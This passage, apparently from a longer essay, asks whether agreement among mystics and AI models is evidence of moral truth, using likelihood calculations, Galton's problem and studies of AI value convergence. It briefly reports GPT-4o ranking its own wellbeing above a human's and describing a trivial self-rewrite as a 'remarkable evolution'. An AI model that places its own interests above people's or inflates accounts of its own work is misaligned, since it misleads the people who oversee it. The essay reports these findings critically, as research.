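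The sceptics' case doesn't rule out agreement on some values. Minds that protect their goals could still come to value keeping promises, for the reason Bostrom gives. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best experience can agree that torture is bad. Leibo and colleagues themselves accept that better information can settle some disputes, and that very different cultures share some "thin" moral principles, such as avoiding harm.

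Partial agreement might not be enough to produce a very good future. Forethought imagines two moral views that each list improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists begin with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty. Eventually they diverge, and one view's ideal future may then exclude the other's. Trade could help. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill suggests that environmentalists might keep the Earth while utilitarians spread joy through distant galaxies, so that both groups would get most of what they want without changing their values.

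Claims of partial convergence can also easily be too vague. Any two minds will probably agree about something, so people who make these claims need to say in advance which questions they expect advanced minds to agree on.

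## Are the witnesses independent?

Agreement among advanced minds, or among mystics, is weaker evidence if some of them learned the answer from others, and a short calculation shows how much weaker.

### What a common source does to the evidence

Suppose an insight has a 20% chance of being real, and each witness reports it with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.4 if it isn't. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If five independent witnesses all report the insight, their ratios multiply to 2⁵ = 32. This raises the odds that the insight is real from 1:4 to 8:1, a probability of 0.89.

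Now add a chance *c* that all the witnesses are repeating one source, and suppose this source is no more reliable than a single witness. If *n* witnesses all report the insight, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{(1-c)\times 0.8^{n} + c\times 0.8}{(1-c)\times 0.4^{n} + c\times 0.4}$$

The top line is the probability of unanimous reports if the insight is real, and the bottom line is the probability if it isn't. Each line adds the probabilities of the two ways of getting unanimity, separate reports and copying.

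| Witnesses, all agreeing | Chance of a common source | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the insight is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0% | 32 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 10% | 7.6 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.7 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10% | 2.3 | 0.36 |

Even a 10% chance of copying cuts the ratio for five witnesses by about three-quarters. If the insight isn't real, five independent witnesses will all report it only about 1% of the time, but five copies of one source will do so 40% of the time. So when a false insight gets unanimous support, copying is usually involved.

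In the last row, twenty unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than five, and only slightly stronger than one. Even if the insight is real, twenty independent witnesses would all report it only about 1% of the time, so perfect agreement suggests that they weren't independent. In this example, unanimity raises the chance of a common source from 10% to 96%. If sixteen of the twenty reported the insight and four didn't, the likelihood ratio would be about 800, because copies never disagree in this model and the split would therefore rule out a common source.

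The numbers are invented and the model is crude. It treats copying as all or nothing, whereas real witnesses borrow some things and add others, and imperfect copies can disagree. It assumes that a common source is equally likely whether or not the insight is real. It also assumes that this source is only as reliable as an ordinary witness, though an exceptionally good source would be worth believing however many people repeated it. The model leaves out anything that could mislead witnesses without any copying, such as a quirk of the human brain.

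### Contact between mystical traditions

Stace's best examples of a unity without distinctions seem to come from four traditions (Hindu, Neoplatonic, Christian and Sufi), but the Neoplatonist Plotinus influenced the Christians and the Sufis.

Plotinus founded Neoplatonism in the third century. Around the year 500, a Christian writing under the name of Dionysius, a convert of St Paul, restated Neoplatonic ideas in Christian terms. Medieval readers believed he was the real Dionysius and gave his works enormous authority. Eckhart and John of the Cross both quote him, and Stace used John's writings to work out what Teresa had experienced. Scholars in ninth-century Baghdad produced an Arabic paraphrase of Plotinus that circulated as the *Theology of Aristotle*, so Muslim and Jewish philosophers read Plotinus without knowing it. Later Sufis and some Kabbalists absorbed ideas from this literature.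 How much it influenced al-Hallaj is less clear, since he died in 922, only a few decades after the paraphrase appeared.

None of this shows that the texts produced the experiences. Eckhart may have had the experience first and then found words for it in Dionysius. But if he took his words from Dionysius, who took his from the Neoplatonists, the similarity between Eckhart's description and Plotinus's is weak evidence that they felt the same thing.

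The Upanishads are much better isolated. Plotinus did join a Roman campaign against Persia, hoping to learn Persian and Indian philosophy, but the emperor died and Plotinus fled before he got there. Zaehner argued that an early Sufi, Abu Yazid, learned Hindu ideas from a teacher from Sind, but other scholars disputed this. There may have been some contact, but nobody has shown that Plotinus or the Sufis learned about mystical union from India.

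The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic mostly written before Buddhism reached China, is another fairly isolated witness. It describes "sitting and forgetting", in which a person lets go of body, perception and knowledge and becomes one with the Way. Love of All Wisdom calls it plausible that pure consciousness events occur in cultures that were not always in contact, and gives examples from the *Yoga Sutras*, Eckhart and Dov Baer. The *Yoga Sutras* are a good choice, but Eckhart and Dov Baer are less clearly independent of each other, because Dov Baer's Hasidism grew out of Kabbalah, which, like Eckhart, drew on Neoplatonism.

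So the dozens of mystics in an anthology may represent about three lineages: one Indian, one Mediterranean and one Chinese. With the same invented numbers and a 10% chance of a common source, agreement among three lineages gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.5, which raises the probability that the insight is real from 0.2 to 0.58. That increase is still substantial, but it is probably too large, because scholars found these passages by looking for them, and nobody has counted the isolated traditions that contain nothing similar.

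Modern mystics are harder to treat as independent witnesses. According to Love of All Wisdom, Gimello taught his students that the category of "mystical experience" grew out of elite nineteenth-century movements such as Theosophy. The Theosophical Society, founded in New York in 1875, taught that the religions share a hidden core, which its members believed they understood better than ordinary believers did. Its members also spread ideas between continents. Gandhi first read the *Bhagavad Gita*, a major Hindu scripture, in London, after two Theosophists asked him to read it with them. Stace compared D. T. Suzuki's list of the features of Zen enlightenment with James's list, but Suzuki had spent years in Illinois and knew James's work. He later belonged to a Theosophical lodge in Kyoto.

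Stace's use of modern reports to fill out old texts is especially open to this problem, because the modern writers may have already met the idea of a common mystical core and supplied the resemblance themselves. But Theosophy can't explain why the *Mandukya Upanishad* resembles Ruysbroeck's writings, since both are centuries older than Theosophy.

### Galton's problem

Anthropologists have worried about this kind of counting since 1888, when E. B. Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in some 350 societies. He counted how often pairs of customs occurred together and took unusually frequent pairings as evidence that one custom helped to cause the other. For example, societies where husbands lived with their wives' families were unusually likely to require them to avoid their parents-in-law. The statistician Francis Galton, who was chairing the meeting, asked how many of the societies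 were independent. If ten of them had inherited or borrowed both customs from one source, they were copies and Tylor should have counted them once. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem.

One remedy is to choose societies that are far apart. In 1969 George Murdock and Douglas White drew up a standard sample of 186 societies, taking one from each group of closely related cultures. This reduces the duplication, though distant societies can also have common ancestors or trade with each other. Another remedy uses a family tree of the societies, often based on their languages. Researchers use the tree to estimate how many times a custom arose on separate branches, instead of counting the societies that have it.

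For mystics, the corresponding number is how many times people who had never heard of an undifferentiated unity began to report one. We can't easily count these cases, because a mystic who had read about the unity might have experienced it anyway. The ancestry of AI models is easier to trace, since researchers often know which company made a model and sometimes which earlier model it came from. Unfortunately, nearly all of these models share a common origin.

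### What AI models have in common

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, list the likely shared causes. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of web text, especially those drawn from Common Crawl, a large public archive. They mostly use the same kind of neural network and train it first to predict the next word. They then use similar methods to make it a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. Patel and colleagues also asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers were generally within the human range but varied less.

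Models also learn from each other, since a developer may deliberately train one model on another's answers, and web text now includes a great deal of AI writing. These connections aren't always public. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though neither company has announced a link between the models.

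Shared mistakes can be evidence that witnesses aren't independent. If two scribes make the same odd mistake, manuscript scholars infer that they probably had a common source, whereas scribes who both write the correct text may have worked from different copies. Likewise, models that agree on a correct answer may each have worked it out, but agreement on a wrong answer needs another explanation. *Correlated Errors* found that models agreed more on their mistakes if they had the same developer or architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, so we can't assume that minds become more independent as they improve.

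A similar result for forecasting is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have put its probability too low.

Questions with no correct answer provide another test, because models can't agree on them by discovering the right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compared these on a scale where 1 is identical. For the 25 models they report in detail, responses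 from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They leave the cause open, but mention shared data and contamination from AI-written text as possibilities.

The gap is large partly because most random pairs answer different requests and so have no topic in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. A smaller effect remained, with the original study's pairs exceeding 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did. Neither study had a reliable human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from paid volunteers, but suspected that AI had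 written most of the submissions.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids the measurement problem by asking for single words. He gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers to that prompt, but only 31% of people in an older survey named it first. Across 20 comparable categories, the top answer averaged 69% among models and 36% among people. The people were American students from around 2004, so a broader group would probably have varied even more. The models agreed much less when asked to name a virtue. Their most common answer, honesty, made up only 23%.

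Parikh also examined when in training this agreement appears, using models whose developers had released intermediate versions. Before post-training, these models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning on example answers then made the largest difference. In one model, it raised the share of answers that matched the most popular one from 23% to 54%, and later training changed little. Some of that increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. But the results suggest that models pick up a preference from web text, and post-training makes them act on it much more consistently.

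These studies are mostly about trees, slogans and exam questions rather than values, but they bear on the formula's denominator, the probability of agreement without insight. If models from competing companies all output "oak", their agreement about honesty or cruelty could easily have the same kind of cause.

### Are models' values becoming more alike?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, provide the best-known evidence of convergence among AI models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, swapping the order to reduce bias. From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number representing how much the model favoured it. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam used to measure capability, had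 more similar utilities.

Someone who believes in moral discovery would predict that models' preferences converge, but so would someone who thinks the models learned from the same text. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that shared training text explains the convergence, though they didn't test this by training models on different text. They also found that weaker models have less coherent preferences. If two models answer inconsistently, their measured utilities will look different even if their underlying preferences are the same. Some of the apparent convergence may therefore come from stronger models answering more consistently.

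The content of these preferences is also hard to defend as moral insight. For example, GPT-4o's preferences ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The similarity seems to persist in newer models. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* makes models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 choose between prominent people, companies and countries in thousands of pairs. Parikh describes the resulting rankings as nearly identical. A preference for one company over another is unlikely to be a timeless moral truth, so the agreement looks more like "oak" than like discovery.

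*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked values across generations of models. The researchers gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international poll, and set each question in 625 different situations. They converted the answers into scores on ten basic values, such as security and self-direction, and compared these scores with those of about 95,000 people. In the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, the answers became more tightly grouped with each generation.

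This shows that each model's own answers have become less scattered, not that different models have converged. Two models can both be very consistent and still disagree. Zhang and colleagues report that successive releases in the same family often have different value profiles.

They do find some agreement between models. They divided the human respondents into five types, and nine of the twelve leading closed-source models they profiled were closest to the same one. That type combines a taste for excitement with an interest in power and independence, and only about a tenth of people belong to it. Galton's question about independence applies here, because OpenAI made six of the nine models. Two versions of Claude were closest to different types.

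Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, looked directly for differences between companies' models. He asked 21 models from six developers to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as a girl taking the family car after her father had told her not to. A representative sample of Americans had rated the same scenes in an earlier survey. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings. Most models judged cruelty and unfairness more harshly than the Americans did, and disloyalty and disobedience more leniently. This gap generally grew as the models became more capable.

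These results can fit with those of Mazeika and colleagues. Models might move away from the average American in roughly the same direction while each company's models remain distinct. The common direction could come from discovering moral truths or from common training. Discovery is a harder explanation for the company clusters, because a moral truth shouldn't depend on which company built the model. Still, Kirgis used only a small set of questions, and his comparison can't show which part of training made the companies' models differ. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) found that how models respond to pressure also depends on which company built them.

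Studies that compare models before and after a change in training give better evidence about cause. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models already distinguish between moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, after learning to predict web text. Post-training then changes how they represent these distinctions, and the changes differ between model families. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that post-training moved Qwen's values towards the human average but moved those of early Llama models in a rather different direction.

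Initial training also creates differences between models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined reward models, which score answers during post-training. Researchers built some on Llama and others on Gemma, Google's open model, using the same amount of further data from the same source. Each reward model still kept some of the biases of the model it was built on.

There is direct evidence that both stages of training shape models' values, but little evidence that models discover values for themselves. Even when models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), the values they all shared were already in the first version.

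For present models, the chance of a common source is therefore close to 100%, not 10%. Unanimous agreement among any number of models would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2, the same as for one witness. This may slightly understate the evidence, since developers make different choices, and models trained only on historical text would be somewhat more independent. But testing fifty more models that learned from the modern web would add very little evidence.

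A common education doesn't always make agreement worthless. Mathematicians learn from the same textbooks, but we trust them when they agree about a proof because each can check the steps. Advanced AIs might be able to check moral arguments in the same way, even if they all began with the same human writing. That would be a good reason not to treat them as mere copies, but only if their checks were good enough to catch errors that the models share.

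Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found a case where AI models' judgements were not independent. They asked 16 models to rate transcripts of mathematics lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds, a kind of text that is rare on the web. The models agreed with each other more than with trained human raters, and higher ratings often went with less learning by the teacher's pupils. Relying on unanimous ratings made the results worse. Judging a lesson is different from checking a moral argument, but if models shared a mistake about ethics, there would be no equivalent of the pupils' test scores to reveal it.

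## Do the questions and definitions build in the agreement?

Independent witnesses can still produce misleading agreement. Suppose a researcher visits ten villages that have had no contact with each other and asks people in each one whether they have ever felt that the mountain was watching them. Some people in every village say yes. They haven't copied each other, but the idea of a watching mountain came from the researcher, and anyone who had felt watched by the river had no chance to say so. Here the misleading agreement comes from the question, but it can also come from how the researcher sums up the answers, if the words are vague, or decides whose answers count.

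### Hood's Mysticism Scale

The psychologist Ralph Hood's Mysticism Scale, published in 1975, is the most widely used measure of mystical experience. Hood turned Stace's list of features into 32 statements, and people rate how well each one fits something they have experienced. Universität Bielefeld's *Mysticism Scale* gives examples such as "I have had an experience which was both timeless and spaceless" and "I have experienced profound joy".

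Researchers then use factor analysis, a method that finds groups of statements people tend to accept or reject together. The statements on Hood's scale usually fall into three groups, or factors. Two correspond to Stace's introvertive and extrovertive experiences. The third, called "interpretation", covers joy, sacredness and a sense of having learned something.

*Dimensions of the Mysticism Scale* (Hood, 2001) found these factors in a group of 1,379 Americans, most of them Christian, and again in groups of 188 Americans and 185 Iranian Muslims. *The Psychology of Mysticism* (Chen, 2026) lists further studies that found them among Chinese Buddhist monks and nuns, Tibetan Buddhists, Chinese Christians and Chinese people with no religion. Gäb relied on results like these to defend a common core.

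The answers can differ from Stace's scheme. Stace had linked ineffability with interpretation, but in Hood's data it belonged at least as much with the introvertive factor. The two kinds of unity were also more closely related among the Americans than among the Iranians. Researchers can therefore use the scale to find features that Stace put in the wrong group, but not features he left out. A nun who felt above all that God had forgiven her can agree that she felt joy and something sacred, but no item lets her report the forgiveness.

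Finding the same factors in two countries is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Factor analysis groups answers that tend to go together, however common or rare they are. The same three factors could appear in a country where most people have felt one with all things and in a country where hardly anyone has. Some statements will also go together because they mean similar things. For example, someone who agrees that all things seemed conscious will probably agree that all things seemed alive.

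The scale also covers a whole lifetime, so different statements can refer to different events. Someone might report profound joy because of a child's birth and timelessness because of a fever. The factors therefore need not describe any single experience.

Chen defends a modified version of the common core thesis, but accepts that these studies test how the features fit together and do not directly examine what people experienced. He thinks the scale's success in so many cultures still suggests that people everywhere can recognise an experience of unity. That seems fair, but recognising a description is easier than giving one unprompted, as the villagers' answers about the mountain show.

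Interviews let people describe their experiences more freely. Science and Belief in Society's *Lived experience of Daoist practices* reports interviews with 19 experienced Daoist monks and nuns, with opening questions based partly on the common core thesis. Some described melting into the universe, much as Stace would have expected. Others described their spirit leaving the body and resonating with divine beings. Stace's list doesn't include journeys among celestial beings, so a questionnaire built from it would have missed most of what made the second group's experiences distinctive.

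In a recent handbook chapter, *The Uncommonness of the Common Core*, Hood and Clark defend this programme of research against critics such as Bernard McGinn and David Wulff, who doubt that a questionnaire can measure mysticism adequately. Their defence relies on James and Stace's distinction between experience and interpretation. They also argue that psychologists define science too narrowly, which leads them to explain transcendent experiences away as illness or as products of culture. Hood and Clark think psychologists should combine measurement with philosophy and theology.

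Combining methods is a good idea, but the scale gives little support to the distinction between experience and interpretation, which the defence depends on. Hood's interpretation factor includes profound joy, which is surely part of how an experience feels and not a later opinion about it. Hood and Clark use Teresa of Ávila to illustrate the tension between an experience and its theological interpretation, but her example supports the common core thesis only if we already accept Stace's way of separating the two.

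The choice to ask about experiences affects the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mystics usually see their experiences as part of a longer effort to transform themselves, and that Sarah Coakley has proposed studying their continuing practices instead of single episodes. Traditions might look less alike if their practices were compared, since a Carmelite nun and a Zen monk spend their days quite differently.

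### The same list in psilocybin trials

Stace's list reached drug research through the American physician Walter Pahnke. *Congruence Between Near-Death and Mystical Experience* (2017) explains that Pahnke drew on James and Stace for a list of nine features. Seven are close to features on Stace's list. The other two are that the state soon passes and that it leaves lasting positive changes.

Pahnke ran the Good Friday Experiment in 1962. Ten theology students took psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, and ten took a placebo, while they all listened to a service in a Boston chapel with a sermon by the Christian mystic Howard Thurman. This setting was very likely to make a drug experience feel religious.

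Pahnke's work led to the Mystical Experience Questionnaire, which researchers now use in many psilocybin trials. People who score highly on it also tend to score highly on Hood's scale. This match suggests that the two questionnaires measure the same thing, which psychologists normally count in a questionnaire's favour. It doesn't independently support Stace's list, because both questionnaires derive from that list.

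The scoring rules narrow the results further. Researchers often classify a volunteer as having had a "complete mystical experience" if they scored at least 60% of the maximum on each of four scales, one of which measures positive mood. Someone who lost all sense of self and was terrified would not qualify. Chen reports the criticism that the questionnaire leaves little room for unpleasant mystical experiences. Symonds, who disliked his trances, would probably not have qualified. With people like him excluded, someone reviewing such trials might conclude that complete mystical experiences are always pleasant.

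Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy*, gave psilocybin to religious leaders who had never taken a psychedelic. Roland Griffiths had also helped develop the current version of the Mystical Experience Questionnaire. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Religious leaders become more effective after two supported psilocybin sessions* that participants described improvements in their religious practice and work as leaders six months after two sessions, compared with a group still waiting for the drug. Presbyterian Outlook reports that 96% of the 24 participants rated one of the sessions among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives.

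The 96% figure measures how important the experiences were, not what they were like. It therefore can't show that clergy of different faiths meet the same reality, which some enthusiasts hoped the trial would show. Two clergy could each rate an experience among the most important of their lives even if they had encountered different things.

The trial was also a poor test of whether people from separate traditions have the same experience. The participants mentioned by Religion News Service were mostly rabbis and Christian clergy, along with a Muslim leader, and these traditions have common roots. They volunteered after seeing advertisements, so they were probably more open to such experiences than most clergy. The comparison group waited for the drug instead of taking a placebo, so everyone knew who had taken psilocybin.

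Zac Kamenetz, a rabbi who took part, told the journalist Michael Pollan that the music and some of the researchers' language had a Christian slant. The music included a good deal of Bach and a Christmas choral work, though also a Hindu chant. If a rabbi's and a priest's accounts matched, the shared setting would be one possible explanation, alongside the drug and the researchers' questions, though a common playlist wouldn't by itself give them the same experience.

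### Asking about the experience and the interpretation separately

Ann Taves and her colleagues designed their Inventory of Nonordinary Experiences (2023) to avoid some of these problems. Chen says it covers a wider range of experiences than the older scales, including possession by spirits, and separates what an experience was like from how the person appraised it. With a survey of this kind, researchers can ask whether someone sensed a presence that nobody else could perceive, and then ask separately what they think it was. A Hindu and an American can then both say yes to the first question, even if the Hindu thinks it was a goddess and the American thinks it was a dead grandfather. If researchers had asked only about sensing the presence of God, they would have counted the American as having had no such experience.

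Taves's team also checked whether people understood the questions as intended. They asked English speakers in the United States and Hindi speakers in India to explain in their own words what the items meant and to describe experiences that fitted. Some items borrowed from other surveys failed this check because people applied them to a wider range of experiences than the researchers had in mind. This is a reason for caution about any scale that has been translated but not checked this way, since two populations can give the same pattern of answers to a statement that they understand differently.

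The inventory is still limited because the researchers choose which experiences to ask about and, as Katz would insist, a person's beliefs may have shaped the experience before anyone asks about it. But its results could count against either side. They would support a common core if people in both countries reported the same features but explained them differently, and would support the constructivists if the features differed too. Hood's scale is much less likely to distinguish these cases.

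### Agreement in vague terms

The vaguer a description is, the more experiences it fits. Chen points out that people who report an experience of oneness don't have to say what they were one with. A Neoplatonist may call it the One, a Sufi may speak of *tawhid* (the oneness of God) and a Daoist may speak of the Way. Chen takes this openness as a sign that the experience comes before the doctrine. But "I felt one with something greater than myself" could also describe what someone feels in a hermit's trance, in a football crowd or at a good choir performance.

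A vague word can still pick out something real. "Animal" is a vague description of a whale, but it rules out seaweed. Likewise, "unity" rules out the Daoists' encounters with divine beings, because an encounter needs two parties. "A new view of reality" rules out much less, since it could describe a mystical vision, a conversion or an introductory physics course.

Detailed agreement is much less likely than vague agreement, but it would be much better evidence that there are moral facts. Suppose two isolated minds both conclude that honesty is good. To use invented numbers again, the chance of this might be 99% if there are moral facts to discover and 90% if there are none, perhaps because honesty is useful to almost anyone. The likelihood ratio is only 1.1. Now suppose both minds work out a detailed rule about when lying is permissible, covering murderers at the door, surprise parties and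 dying patients, and the two rules match. The chance of this might be 20% if there are moral facts and 2% if there are none, so the ratio is 10.

Moral verdicts are vague in a similar way, because calling something "wrong" doesn't explain why it is wrong. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested whether people and AI models that reach the same verdict do so for the same reasons. They took 500 short moral cases from an existing test and had three people judge each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 judged the same cases, and each matched the majority human verdict 88% to 89% of the time. For three of the five types of case, the people and the models also picked their reasons from a fixed list.

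In one case, someone is asked, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?", and answers that they don't have to because they stole the car. Everyone rejected this excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong. The difference would matter if the driver's excuse were instead that they had borrowed the car with permission. Someone who thinks the toll applies no matter where the car came from would still reject the excuse, but someone who had objected to the theft would need a new reason to reject it.

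For questions about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38% of the time), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also mentioned promise-keeping much less often than people did, and tended to treat everyday wrongs as disrespect.

Machidon and colleagues also measured how much the moral principles picked by two judges overlapped. They divided the number of principles that both judges had picked by the number that at least one had picked. If one judge picks harm and disrespect and the other picks harm and dishonesty, they share one principle out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. The table gives the averages.

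| Who is compared | Everyday wrongs | Duties and excuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Two leading models | 0.69 | 0.48 |

People overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the models, so the low overlap between people and models is not strong evidence of an alien morality. There were also only five people, all from a broadly Central European background. The leading models' close agreement with each other, even about reasons, is more striking, and it probably reflects their similar training. The reasons the models gave may not have produced their verdicts, because a model can pick a plausible reason afterwards, as people often do.

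### When is a value universal?

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* reports that honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six of the models it studied. Each model began with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation). It wrote itself new instructions, tested them in conversations with a copy of itself, and then kept them, rejected them or declared that it had finished. Each model did this nine times, three with no assigned goal, three with the goal of making itself happier, and three with the goal of making itself better.

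The finding depends on a series of coding decisions. A Claude model split the first and last set of instructions from each run into single statements, picked out the statements that embraced something good, and named the value in each. Keyword rules sorted these names into 21 groups. A value counted as present in a run if the last set of instructions embraced it, and as universal if it was present in at least five of every model's nine runs.

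Because the rule required only five of nine runs, a model could leave out honesty in four runs and honesty would still count as universal. Each of the three universal values was present in exactly five runs for at least one model, so none would have been universal if the rule had required six. If it had required four, helpfulness would also have counted, because only GPT-4o included it in fewer than five runs, and it did so in four.

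The way the study grouped words into values also mattered. GPT-4o rarely used words like "honest" or "truth", but the study counted its talk of accuracy and transparency as honesty. That is reasonable, though information can be accurate without being honest in the way a person is. The study was stricter about safety, which it didn't count as one of the Claude models' values because they wrote it into their instructions as a rule to follow, not as something they embraced.

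These decisions were sensible and openly explained, but they mean that "universal" describes a pattern that appeared after sorting and counting in a particular way. The instructions may also have encouraged some of the agreement, because models in the improvement runs were asked "What values do you want to preserve or enhance?", which invites a list of admirable qualities. The model that named the values was also one of the six in the experiment, so it may have described the other models' values in its own usual terms.

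Even when every model writes "be honest", the models may disagree about when to lie, how much information to volunteer and what to do when honesty would hurt someone. One Claude run ended with eight words of instructions: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Very few minds would have to object to these instructions. Even a mind that wanted to make paperclips could accept them, since it would want to learn the truth about how to do that.

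The study also measured what the models wrote about themselves, which can differ from how they behave. GPT-4o kept the language of the shared values through 101 rounds of rewriting. In one round it announced a "remarkable evolution" after keeping the same eight sections and mostly swapping adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced". To test whether such changes mattered, the study generated answers to the same questions under the old and new instructions. In all 20 comparisons for GPT-4o, the judge's preference changed when the order of the answers was swapped, so it had no stable preference for either version. Calling such a change a "remarkable evolution" is not very honest, even if the model sincerely valued honesty in some sense.

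Stated values don't show how a model will behave, and the comparison was the study's only test of behaviour. The judge was the same model under its earlier instructions. It only had to pick the better answer, so the comparison didn't test whether any of the models was honest when a lie would have been useful.

### Choosing witnesses by their answers

A researcher can ask a precise and neutral question and still create agreement by discounting answers that don't fit. Stace did something like this when he decided that Teresa had experienced an undifferentiated unity which she never described. Zaehner favored the opposite answer, ranking mystics who met a personal God above those who reported only unity. Neither man was dishonest. Each thought he understood the mystics better than they understood themselves, and he may have been right about some of them.

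The effect is easy to calculate with the numbers from the earlier example, in which each witness reports an insight with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.4 if it isn't. Suppose a researcher dismisses a share *d* of the witnesses who don't report it, and readers see only the ones who remain. Each remaining witness who reports the insight then has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{0.8\,/\,(0.8 + 0.2(1-d))}{0.4\,/\,(0.4 + 0.6(1-d))}$$

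If nobody is dismissed, the ratio is 2. As *d* rises, almost every remaining witness reports the insight whether or not it is real, and the ratio falls towards 1. The table starts from a 20% chance that the insight is real and shows how that chance changes when readers see five independent witnesses who all agree.

| Share of dissenters dismissed | Likelihood ratio for five witnesses | Probability that the insight is real |
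| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 32 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 9.1 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.20 |

In the last row, five witnesses agree, but readers learn nothing from their agreement. The calculation assumes that readers don't know how many people the researcher dismissed. If they knew, they could add the dissenters back to the count and recover most of the lost information.

Definitions can also build in agreement, though less visibly. Love of All Wisdom points out that nobody has a vision of Jesus without having heard of Jesus. So by excluding visions and voices, Stace removed the experiences in which the influence of culture is easiest to see. He had other reasons for excluding them, but his conclusion covers only the remaining experiences and reveals little about religious experience as a whole.

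The American writer Ken Wilber further narrows whose testimony counts. He treats experiences that people can repeat by following a practice, such as meditation, as the core of the great religious traditions. Most Buddhists, including most monks, have never meditated, so he relies on a small elite of masters. But the scholars Robert Sharf and Wilhelm Halbfass observe that three such masters, Zhiyi, Buddhaghosa and Shankara, never refer to their own experiences in their works and appeal instead to the authority of their traditions. The Buddhist philosopher Candrakirti warned his readers that experience is unreliable. Love of All Wisdom argues that the scholar Ninian Smart made a related mistake by assuming that philosophers who described an experience must have had it.

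It is fine to trust experts more than beginners, but we can identify Broad's microscopists by their training, before we know what they will report seeing. Wilber could choose his masters similarly, for example by including everyone who has meditated for ten thousand hours, and then accept whatever they say.

Religious authorities also influenced which mystics' accounts survived, and this may have hidden agreement between traditions. The Church burned Marguerite Porete and her book, and the text survived because copies circulated without her name. If authorities tended to suppress mystics who claimed to be identical with God, the surviving Christian texts will look more orthodox, and less like the Upanishads, than the full range of Christian experience did. So this selection doesn't always favour the common core thesis.

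The convergence claim can become true by definition, depending on what "sufficiently advanced" means. Suppose someone claims that all sufficiently advanced minds value kindness, and engineers then build a mind that surpasses every human at science, strategy and persuasion but cares only about paperclips. The claimant could accept this mind as a counterexample, or they could say that a mind with such a foolish goal isn't really advanced. If they always give the second answer, the claim no longer predicts anything about the minds that people build.

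Philosophers can have good reasons to include moral understanding in their idea of rationality, as Smith did when he described fully rational people. It becomes a problem when someone uses one definition to establish the agreement and another to draw the practical conclusion. "Every mind with perfect moral judgement will be kind" may well be true, but it wouldn't reassure someone about to switch on a mind known only to be good at engineering. To avoid this, a supporter of convergence could choose in advance a measure of advancement that doesn't mention values, such as success at forecasting or proving theorems, and count every mind that passes as advanced.

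AI developers also select models for the values they express, and for good reason. A company that found its new model praising cruelty would retrain it before release, or not release it at all. Machidon and colleagues mention an influential 2021 paper that set out the aim of building helpful, honest and harmless assistants. When outsiders later compare released models and find honesty in all of them and helpfulness in nearly all, the agreement partly reflects what developers selected for. Curiosity isn't among those three aims, but Anthropic has said that it trains Claude to be curious.

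For values that every large developer insists on, this selection is probably close to the last row of the table. No major company would knowingly release a chatbot that openly favoured deceiving its users, so the absence of such chatbots is almost no evidence about whether intelligent minds tend to reject deception. Agreement on questions developers never thought to check would be more informative, although shared training text could still explain it. The values of the versions developers rejected would also be more informative, but developers rarely publish them.

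## Can something other than truth explain the agreement?

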